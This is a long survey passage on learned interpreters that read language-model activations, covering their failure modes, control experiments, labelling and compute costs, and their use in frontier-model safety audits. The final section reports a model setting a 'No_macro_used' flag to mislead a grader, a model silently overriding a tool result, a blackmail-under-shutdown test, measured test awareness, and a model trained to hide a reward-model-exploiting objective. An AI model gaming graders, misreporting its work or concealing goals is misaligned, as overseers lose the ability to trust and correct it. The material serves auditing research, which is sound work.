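Learned explainers were encoding answers in their explanations before anyone applied them to language models. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers made of two networks trained together. A *selector* marks the parts of an input that matter, and a *predictor* names the class from those parts alone. On images of handwritten digits, the predictor was right 96% of the time when the selector could mark only one pixel per image.

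The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. The selector had recognized the digit and used the pixel's position to pass on the answer, as if it marked the first pixel for a zero, the second for a one, and so on. Jethani and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal under three common conditions: the input determines the class, there are at least as many input features as classes, and training penalizes larger selections. The best-scoring explainer then marks at most one feature.

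They also proved that such explainers can leave out a feature that controls which rule applies. Suppose a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can read the blood test and mark only the scan, and the predictor can infer the blood test result from that choice. A doctor would see an explanation that omits the blood test, although it mattered for every patient.

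Their remedy is to score selections with a new predictor, trained on randomly chosen parts of the input. Because this predictor wasn't trained with the selector, it can use only what the marked pixels contain. An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor are also trained together, and Lek and colleagues used a separate reader as a similar check. If that reader can answer questions from the description, the information isn't in a code that only the verbalizer and reconstructor share. Individual claims can still be false, since the reader can guess the subject from a wrong but related detail.

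### Rebuilding the text, or knowing the answer already

An activation oracle can give a correct answer for the wrong reason. It may use text inversion, which means answering from text it has recovered from the activation, or it may rely on what it learned as a language model. Neither shows what the target was doing with the text.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoders read anything from a model's activations beyond the input text. They used a standard set of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The LatentQA decoder, reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 64%. Llama, given the text and the question but no activations, also averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, 68% to 61%. They then trained a model to rebuild the input from the activations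 and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama, which again did about as well as the decoder. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a decoder reads anything beyond the input.

One experiment tested for knowledge that only the target had by fine-tuning target models on biographies of invented people. In the first version, a person's name gave clues to the answers, and the LatentQA decoder named the country of origin correctly 72% of the time. Shuffling the facts among the people cut accuracy to 3%, so the decoder had mostly been guessing from the names. With invented names and invented attributes, it scored zero.

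The reverse test, in which only the decoder was taught the invented facts, gives even clearer evidence. The decoder still "read" the facts from the target's activations with 12% to 45% accuracy, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may account for some of this accuracy, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but none of it can come from the target's knowledge. The newer oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, trained on more kinds of data, do recover some facts about invented people, so the failure is not universal.

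Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle without clues from nearby text. They gave a Qwen3 model complete problems and versions with a key fact missing, then found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared token for token in its reasoning on both. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In 59% of cases, it reported missing information when nothing was missing.

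The oracle did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but most of that success also had a simpler explanation. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after Jakkli and colleagues excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They also edited the earlier reasoning while keeping the tokens under study the same. In one case the target had been checking 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and they changed this to a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it received. Every correct update in the 15 edited cases repeated a nearby keyword in this way.

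On topics that the Chinese government censors, information already in the oracle made it hard to tell what it had read from the activations. Qwen3 contains information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings but often refuses to discuss them or gives answers that contradict it. Its oracle is a fine-tuned copy, so it contains the same information. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because fine-tuning had weakened the censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle.

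Bauer and colleagues think some of these tests were too harsh. One task was to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. The original oracle tends to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so it got 50% accuracy on Bauer and colleagues' version of the task. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was right, and its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, was 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC and got 0.60 at best on 20 prompts. On the task about abandoned reasoning, supplying activations from 50 tokens instead of one raised the original oracle's score on a similar model from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5, which beat the score of a version that saw only the text. Bauer and colleagues' improved oracle also responds more to differences in earlier context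 when the tokens are identical.

There is some direct evidence that an interpreter can read information from the target's activations. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to those activations, which left the target's writing almost unchanged. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read the output did not. This is only one example, and the researchers made the change artificially, but nearby text cannot explain the oracle's detection.

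The wording of a question can suggest an answer to the interpreter. "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests an explanation that "Why did the assistant answer with this?" does not. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into question-answering oracles, simple rewordings of the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA's description is better evidence in this respect because it is written without a question. Someone using an oracle can partly check for this effect by varying the wording and including questions whose correct answer is no.

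### Does a model explain itself best?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to build an interpreter from a copy of its target. They trained several language models to describe the sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B, given only each feature's vector, and scored the descriptions by their similarity to existing labels. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not in the training data. Here the score was the correlation between where a vector is truly active and where the description implies it should be. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

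| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained map between the models at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained map | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (SelfIE, best of five) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

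Having activations similar to the target's seems to matter more for an explainer model than being larger or being the target itself. The target's predecessor explained it as well as the target explained itself, while a model almost nine times larger did worse. On whole activations, both explainers that were unrelated to the target or larger than it did worse than the crude method of copying the label of the most similar known feature. Training the map between explainer and target beforehand recovered much of the loss.

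The advantage also appeared when models predicted the results of experiments. Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how patching its own activations would change its output in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama. When the experiment removed a hint from the prompt, the figures were 83% and 58%. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

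An interpreter shared among successive versions of one model might therefore lose little. One shared across model families would need a good translation for each target and probably more examples. The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* lost much less when its decoder came from another family, but it was tested on questions about the input text, which is easier to recover than the effect of an intervention.

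An interpreter that is a copy of the target shares the target's knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether an answer came from the target's activations or from what the interpreter already knew, as with the censored topics. The copy may also inherit a tendency to withhold information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that oracles built on models trained to hide a word rarely recovered the word their own model was hiding. A copy is therefore a poor interpreter for a model that an auditor suspects of hiding something. An oracle trained on the original model and applied to the suspect version avoids this problem, provided the original is available.

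### What each control rules out

The conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations, as well as tasks where reconstructing the text cannot help. Other controls test other explanations for a correct answer.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What could still be wrong |
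|---|---|---|
| No activation | The question and the interpreter's knowledge were enough | The activation may only have identified the topic |
| Activation shuffled in from another input | A stock answer that suits any input | The answer may come from rebuilt text |
| Text only, given to an ordinary copy of the interpreter | Anyone could have answered by reading the text | The copy may have been poor at the task or unwilling to answer |
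| Same nearby tokens, different earlier context | The interpreter copied nearby words | It may have recovered the earlier words |
| Same full text, differently fine-tuned targets | Any explanation based on the text | Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually obvious traces |
| A reader that never trained with the verbalizer | A private code carried the information | Single claims may be false |
| An edit to the description, converted back into activations | The edited concept has no influence on behavior | The original description may be false |

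Shuffling activations between inputs is usually better than leaving the activation out. An oracle has never trained without an activation and may behave oddly when one is missing, whereas a real activation from another input resembles those it trained on. In the example with 20 words, shuffling exposes the lazy interpreter because its answers are just as good with the wrong activations.

A tie with the text-only baseline is harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues point out that a text-only copy of the target can compute the same activations for itself, so it might match an oracle that reads perfectly. The oracle would then add little for monitoring, but it could still show a researcher what a particular activation contains. The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* explicitly writes out a reconstruction of the source text, and a separate, unmodified model answers from it. A user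 can inspect the reconstruction to see where an error came from, but the reconstruction loses anything in the target's state that the text does not express.

Each claim also needs its own test, since one description can contain both true and false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. A claim can meet both criteria without describing what the model goes on to compute, and testing that requires an intervention.

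Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system message rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of Opus's activation at one token of the system message, the same kind of edit that had turned "rabbit" into "mouse" in Claude's couplet. Adding the resulting vector to the activation produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. This is better evidence than the couplet, where the edit could have worked by promoting the word "mouse" directly. But the setup was fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public service.

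Even a clean result would mainly validate the reconstructor. It would show that the "penalty" direction affects behavior, but that direction might have the same effect on a model that had never represented the reward. A stricter test would remove the direction for a claim the NLA made and, separately, the direction for an equally relevant claim it did not make. If the description was accurate, only the first removal should change the behavior.

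## What do training data and computing cost, and when does reuse pay?

Most interpreter training, and most tests of whether an interpreter is guessing, require cases with known answers. Getting a known answer about a short text costs a fraction of a cent, but getting one about a whole network usually requires another round of fine-tuning. Very few frontier models have known answers.

### Where the right answers come from

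| Source of the label | What it can teach an interpreter | What it leaves out | Cost of one more example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact planted in the prompt | How activations encode instructions, personas and assumptions | States that nobody thought to plant | One run of the target, plus a written question and answer |
| The text itself | Which words and facts an activation retains | Anything the text does not state | One run of the target |
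| A summary by another model | Themes, and what is likely to come next | Anything a reader of the text could not guess | One run of the target, plus the summary |
| A fine-tuned copy with known behavior | What a change in weights did | Side effects that nobody recorded | A fine-tuning run |
| An artificial network with a known program | A complete algorithm | The disorder of networks trained on data | Compiling or building a network |
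| The output of a per-model method | Meanings of features, effects of interventions | Whatever the method misses or gets wrong | One per-model analysis |

Labels from text take little computing because one run of the target model on a passage can support several questions. For *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV), the language model Qwen3-14B wrote 950,716 question-answer pairs about 244,662 passages. No passage exceeds 64 tokens, so the pairs come from at most 16 million tokens of text. Another training stage, in which UAV learns to reproduce the input, uses 469,309 texts.

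Making the pairs still took some care. A question had to call its subject "this person" or "this place" and could not copy four consecutive words from the passage. When a passage came from a labelled dataset, the answer could not repeat the label. Without such rules, the decoder could have learned to answer from the question alone or to output one of a few category names.

Summaries written by another model contain that model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt they used to get summaries from Claude steers its answers. They mostly used ordinary text for this step because, in a chat, Claude would also have had to guess at the assistant's persona.

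Per-model methods can supply training labels about the target model's computation. Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own computations, got labels from existing feature descriptions, activation patching, and removing parts of the input. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for training. With 0.8% of the labelled features, a model explaining itself did about as well as a method that copied the label of the most similar feature from the full set. The patching labels are the most trustworthy because the experiment directly measures the answer, whereas feature descriptions are written by another model and may be wrong.

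### Why networks are the most expensive examples

An interpreter that should work across networks has to learn from many of them, because each network is a single training example, however many weights it has. Researchers have limited the computing needed to produce these examples by using tiny networks, such as Kabra and colleagues' 4,400 transformers, or near-copies of one parent network, such as Atkinson's 60,000 image classifiers. Reordering a network's neurons produces more copies, but they show the interpreter no new behavior.

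A compiler such as Tracr makes networks with known programs cheaply, but compiled networks are the least like trained ones. AI agents can now build more varied networks at a higher price. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports that a set of 34 agent runs on algorithmic and language tasks cost $449 with Claude Opus 5.5, $102 with Sonnet 5.5 and $71 with Haiku 5.5. That is between $2 and $13 per run, after roughly $1,240 of exploratory runs. At $2 each, building one network for every question-answer pair in UAV would cost about $1.9 million, before the cost of training an interpreter on them.

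Training without labels removes only part of this cost, because it still requires thousands of networks. In *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, Dordevic (2023) considered interpretability labels too expensive to collect and used labels that were easier to get, such as a network's accuracy or which class was missing from its training data. Before training the interpreter on these labels, Dordevic trained it to fill in hidden chunks of weights, much as some language models learn by filling in hidden words. This first stage improved results on almost all the tasks about accuracy and training settings, especially with few labelled examples, but worsened them on the easier version of the missing-class task.

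For frontier models, the supply of networks to train an interpreter on is a tighter limit than the price. A developer could fine-tune one frontier model thousands of times, but training an interpreter on those copies would not prepare it for a new base model.

### Learning from cheap, inaccurate labels

Labels do not have to be accurate for an interpreter to learn the right answers, as long as the errors average out. Covert, Kim and colleagues, in *Stochastic Amortization*, worked out when this holds. For a given input, let y be the true answer, ỹ a noisy label, ȳ the average of all the labels the method might give, and f the network's prediction. The expected training loss is

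$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tilde y)^2\big]=(f-\bar y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)$$

The variance does not depend on f, so training moves the prediction towards ȳ. If the method is unbiased, ȳ equals y, so the network can learn the right answer even if every label is wrong.

Suppose the true answer is 5 and the labels are 3 or 7 with equal probability. The average squared loss for a network that outputs f is (f − 5)² + 4, which is lowest at the correct answer. Now suppose the labelling method adds 2 to every label, so the labels are 5 or 9. The loss becomes (f − 7)² + 4, and training leads the network to output 7. The lowest loss is 4 in both cases, so a developer who watched only the training loss could not tell which network was wrong.

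Noisy labels slow training. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues proved an upper bound on the remaining error that grows with the variance of the labels and shrinks in proportion to 1/(T + 1) after T training steps, so more labels can make up for noisier ones.

In one experiment, a network was trained to predict Shapley values for images divided into 196 patches. The training labels came from KernelSHAP with 512 to 3,072 samples per image, and the network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000. The two methods were also compared at equal total compute. Direct estimation used 2,440 samples per image, while the amortized method used 2,257 and put the remaining compute into training the network. The amortized method had lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. It did poorly when its labels came from SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator.

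The gain was larger for estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, a task where each label takes a lot of computation. With only five samples per example, the raw estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, and the network trained on them reached 0.81. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with 250 examples and grew as the number of examples increased towards 10,000.

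Interpretability labels are often biased. A language model that describes features from their strongest examples may consistently describe them too broadly, and more labels from the same model would repeat the error. Free-text labels also can't be averaged, so an interpreter trained on them learns how often the labeller writes each description, including its typical mistakes. Still, some errors seem to cancel out. When Li and colleagues measured how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, their trained explainer scored about 45 out of 100, compared with 43 for the labels it had learned from.

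### The computing bill for an interpreter

UAV needs a new adapter for each target model and each layer. For a 12-billion-parameter target and a 4-billion-parameter decoder, one pass through the data takes 2.7 GPU-hours in the first stage and 11.6 in the second. If the target decodes its own activations, the same stages take 7.1 and 26.5 GPU-hours. The smaller decoder saves more than half the computation, with only a slightly higher final loss (1.66 against 1.60). The researchers run the target once and store its activations, so it does not have to stay in memory during training.

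Teaching an existing interpreter to answer a new kind of question also costs more than training on the new questions alone, which can make it worse at the old ones. When the UAV researchers continued training a version on facts alone after it had been trained on classification and gist, it learned the facts, but its score on the older tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on old and new questions together kept the score at 0.314, but it meant training on the old data again.

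Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need far more computation. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, excluding the initial supervised training, and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Running the NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical to read in full. They also rule out running an NLA on every token of a production training run, where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a simple classifier might need little enough computation to be practical.

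### The computing bill for per-model analysis

SAEs take a lot of computing to train, mainly because they need activations from what is typically hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. They can also be larger than the network they explain. For example, the biggest SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model have almost 5 billion parameters. Some of this computing may be avoidable, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extra data brings less and less improvement as the budget grows from 5 million to 500 million tokens.

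*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes a dictionary that takes much less computing to build and is made from the target model's own activations. To reconstruct a new activation, ITDA picks the existing entry that matches best, subtracts it, and repeats this on what remains. If the final error is above a threshold, ITDA adds the activation to the dictionary, labelled with the prompt and token it came from.

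Building an ITDA dictionary for GPT-2 Small took 8 minutes on average, compared with 2 to 8 hours for an SAE. About a million tokens were enough, so Leask and colleagues could build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer GPU, using activations they had collected through a remote service. On Pythia models, ITDA rebuilt activations better than the oldest type of SAE but worse than newer ones, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than SAEs. The labels that come with dictionary entries can also mislead, as with one entry that was labelled "a" but responded to offers of help with homework.

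ITDA also moves some computation from training to use, because it searches for the feature strengths separately for each activation. It does not reduce the computation needed to run the target model. Leask and colleagues could not run standard evaluations on the two large Llama models because collecting enough activations was too expensive.

After training a dictionary, researchers have to find out what its features mean. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) calculates the cost of having a language model describe a feature by multiplying the numbers of input and output tokens by their respective prices and adding the results. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group, used about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per description. At GPT-4o-mini's prices of $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens, that is 0.016 cents per feature, or about $160 for a million features. The cost depends heavily on which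 model writes the descriptions. For one set of GPT-2 features, *Semantic Regexes* puts it at $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o.

Newer methods spend some of these savings on testing the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent goes through four rounds of proposing a description, writing test cases, checking them against the feature's real activity and revising. This takes 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens, and costs 34 times as much as a single description. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write descriptions and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to score them, and the scoring uses most of the tokens. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an actual cost of $28.76 for 141 features of a model that predicts protein structures.

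| Labelling method | Cost per feature |
|---|---|
| Methods before 2024, as EleutherAI estimated | About 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's 2024 method, with Llama 3.1 | 0.09 cents |
| EleutherAI's 2024 method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 cents |
| Agent with four rounds of tests, with GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 cents |
| Agent with four rounds of tests, with frontier models | Up to 13 cents |
| Description by GPT-5.2, scoring by GPT-5 mini | 2.4 cents |
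| Features of the protein model | 20 cents |

The Boltz-1 search produced only about 17 features that counted as finds, at a cost of $1.69 each. Restricting the search to features that also appeared in separately trained dictionaries cut the cost to $0.33 per find, but it produced only about half as many finds and requires training the other dictionaries.

Circuit analysis adds a cost for each prompt. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* counts an average of 4,188 active features per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B. Describing all of them would cost about $98 per prompt for Llama and $122 for Gemma. If researchers describe only the 100 features that most influence the answer, the cost is at most $2.35. These figures assume that no descriptions are reused between prompts. In practice, researchers can reuse a description whenever the same feature is active on a later prompt, so the cost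 per prompt should fall as they analyze more prompts.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) reports GPU time rather than price. Storing the activations for 24 million tokens takes about 5 GPU-hours, and all later analyses reuse them. For every 1,000 features, finding what activates them takes about 8 GPU-hours, and studying their effects on 15 possible next tokens takes another 12. At that rate, one layer with 16,000 features would take 320 GPU-hours. This is more than half the GPU time used for the Gemma NLA's reinforcement learning, although *Circuit Insights* used an older type of GPU.

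### Training a model to write the labels

Researchers can also amortize the labelling of features. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's dictionary vector into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature. Labelling a new feature then takes only a short fixed prompt and at most 15 tokens of output, with no search for example texts.

Meng and colleagues took their training labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, and first checked 200 of them by hand. For 155 features, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. The description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. Errors on this scale are unlikely to cancel out, so they had another language model filter the labels. If that rate held throughout, 12,000 good labels would require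 about 104,000 descriptions, which would cost $17 at EleutherAI's lowest price and about $2,500 at 2.4 cents each.

Most of the learning came from the first 1,500 examples. The table gives the percentage of unseen features whose new description agreed with the existing label, according to a judge model. The labeller was Gemma 3 27B.

| Training examples | Features that passed the ordinary filter | Features that passed a stricter filter |
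|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 |

Agreement of 56% is low for a system meant to replace labelling, especially since the judge also accepted broader, narrower and closely associated concepts. The tests also leave out the many features with no clear pattern, though the system will still write descriptions for them. But some of the descriptions that disagree may be better than the existing labels. For a feature that responds to the word "lively", Neuronpedia's label is about energetic social activities, while the trained model wrote "lively atmosphere".

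Without more training, the trained labeller reached 64% to 66% agreement on the corresponding tests for a second, smaller dictionary for the same layer. To reuse it on other models in the Gemma family, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map on ordinary text, with no new labels. On features of the 4-billion-parameter model, the 27-billion-parameter labeller with this map reached 33% under the ordinary filter, compared with 38% for a labeller trained directly on that model. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it did slightly better than the directly trained labeller, but both scored below 20%.

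### How many uses repay the training?

Let C be the cost of training an interpreter, p the cost of one per-model analysis, and a the cost of one query to the interpreter. Answering n questions costs np with per-model analysis and C + na with the interpreter. The interpreter is cheaper when C + na < np, which gives

$$n>\frac{C}{p-a}$$

as long as p is greater than a. If a query costs more than the analysis it replaces, no amount of reuse repays the training. An NLA is in this position if a team already has a labelled SAE that answers its question, because the SAE reads an activation with little more than one matrix multiplication.

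Whether reuse pays depends on what counts as a use. Suppose a developer wants to know what fine-tuning did to ten copies of one model. An AI agent can investigate each copy for $50. The developer could instead train an interpreter to read the weights, using 4,660 other copies as Goel and colleagues did. If each of those copies costs $2 to make and training the interpreter costs $680, the upfront cost C is $10,000. At 5 cents per query, the interpreter is cheaper only if n, the number of copies investigated, exceeds 10,000/49.95, or about 200. For ten copies, the agent would cost $500 and the interpreter slightly more than $10,000. For a company that hosts 5,000 fine-tuned copies for its customers, the agent would cost $250,000 and the interpreter about $10,250.

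Now suppose the same developer wants to read 10,000 activations from each of the ten copies, and an agent can investigate an activation for 10 cents. Training an NLA for the base model takes 576 GPU-hours, or $1,728 at $3 per hour. The NLA then uses 500 tokens per activation, which cost 0.05 cents at $1 per million tokens. It saves $0.0995 per activation compared with the agent, so it recovers its training cost after about 17,400 activations. For all 100,000 activations, the agent would cost $10,000 and the NLA $1,778. Training an interpreter for these ten copies therefore saves money when it is used once per activation, although it would lose money if it were used only once per model.

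This assumes that one NLA can read all ten copies. Ten unrelated models would each need their own NLA, which would raise the total to $17,330 and make the agent cheaper for the same number of activations. Reuse saves money only on models that the interpreter can read without retraining.

The formula also treats the two answers as equally good. An agent can run experiments on an activation, while an NLA description may contain false claims, so *a* should include the cost of checking doubtful answers.

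Cheaper per-model analysis makes amortization harder to justify. Suppose a labeller like SAEVerbalizer costs $100 to train, including its labels, and almost nothing to run. If per-model analysis costs 13 cents per feature, as it did with methods before 2024, the labeller would pay for itself after about 770 features. At 0.09 cents per feature, it would have to label about 110,000 features to break even. At 0.016 cents, it would have to label 625,000, more than twice the 262,000 features in the dictionaries that Meng and colleagues used. Agents that test each description raise the cost per feature again, which restores the case for a trained labeller, but only if its descriptions are as good as the tested ones.

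### When the next model arrives

A new model generation can end an interpreter's useful life before it has reached the threshold. Suppose each update costs a fraction u of the original training. Over G generations, the average number of uses needed per generation is

$$n>\frac{C}{p-a}\cdot\frac{1+(G-1)u}{G}$$

If every generation needs full retraining, u is 1 and the NLA in the example needs about 17,400 activations per generation to break even. If an update costs 30% as much as full retraining, the average over four generations falls to about 8,300. More frequent releases leave a team less time to reach either number.

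The value of u depends on what the developer can reuse. UAV's passages, questions and answers remain valid for any target, so a developer only has to run the new model on them and train again. Labels from per-model methods mostly can't be reused, because they describe the old model's features or results of experiments on it. Translating the new model's activations into the old model's avoids the need for new labels, but Meng and colleagues' results suggest that this can reduce accuracy even within one model family.

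Retraining also takes time, which matters most just before a release, when safety audits take place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically start their NLAs for Claude from early snapshots of a model, taken before or soon after reinforcement learning begins. NLAs seem to transfer between versions of a model, so the developer can begin training one before the final version exists.

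## What has each approach delivered on frontier models?

The best-documented use of a learned interpreter on a frontier model is probably Anthropic's pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the model's activations. Because many specific claims in NLA descriptions are false, the researchers mostly treated the descriptions as leads and looked for other evidence.

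### Two odd behaviors in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a Russian reply, and it still did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the drink to champagne. The NLA's descriptions also referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", so the word does not seem to have been the trigger. The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

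The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from faint cues that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Guessing the user's native language helps a model predict such answers. The researchers later found examples of this kind in the training data. These examples are good evidence because they exist whether or not the NLA is accurate, although only retraining without them could confirm that they caused the behavior.

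The descriptions were useful here partly because, before reading them, nobody had a reason to ask whether Opus thought the user was Russian.

In the second case, a user gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, even though its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later reused that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

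They checked this account with an attribution graph, the per-model method that traces how features influence one another on a single prompt. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, the first more strongly. The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but the conclusion about intent depends on the NLA alone.

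NLA descriptions also suggested a hidden motive in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. During training, the model was told not to use macros for a task, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. The code already showed that this value was false, so what the NLA added was an explanation of why the model included the variable.

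### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves as it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning in one transcript did not mention a test. The NLA's descriptions of the same transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

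To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and flagged the transcript if a grader model found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The results covered seven tests of alignment and nine of capability:

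- On 10 of the 16 tests, the NLA method flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, no transcript mentioned a test in its text.
- Written awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.
- Among 50 of Anthropic's internal coding transcripts, the method flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing tests.

The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. But that figure comes from only two cases in 50, so the true rate for such transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A test with a rate just above 5% therefore may not differ from ordinary use.

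The percentages also depend on how many tokens one samples. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10% of transcripts, and sampling 50 would flag about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the passages expressing it were a small part of long responses.

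The researchers ran two further checks on whether the measure follows what the model believes. First, they made a *steering vector* by subtracting the model's activations on a control prompt from those on a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding the vector to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. This shows that the NLA can detect such a signal, but the result is weaker evidence about beliefs that arise naturally because the researchers added the signal themselves. Second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For instance, a chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

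One alternative explanation is that the NLA, rather than Opus, recognizes the test. The NLA began as a copy of Opus, and its descriptions sometimes named SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely than it would be for a model that reads the whole transcript, because the NLA receives one activation at a time, but they acknowledge that it could still infer things the activation does not encode. Researchers could also ask Opus whether the transcript was a test, but the question might prompt it to work this out for the first time, and a deceptive model might lie.

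### Auditing agents with different tools

The closest thing to a head-to-head comparison is an experiment in which AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers first trained this model on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and hide this.

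The auditing agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search the target's training data, and use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, and not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their judgment on 22 reports.

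| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text, including the invented documents | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining and later training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

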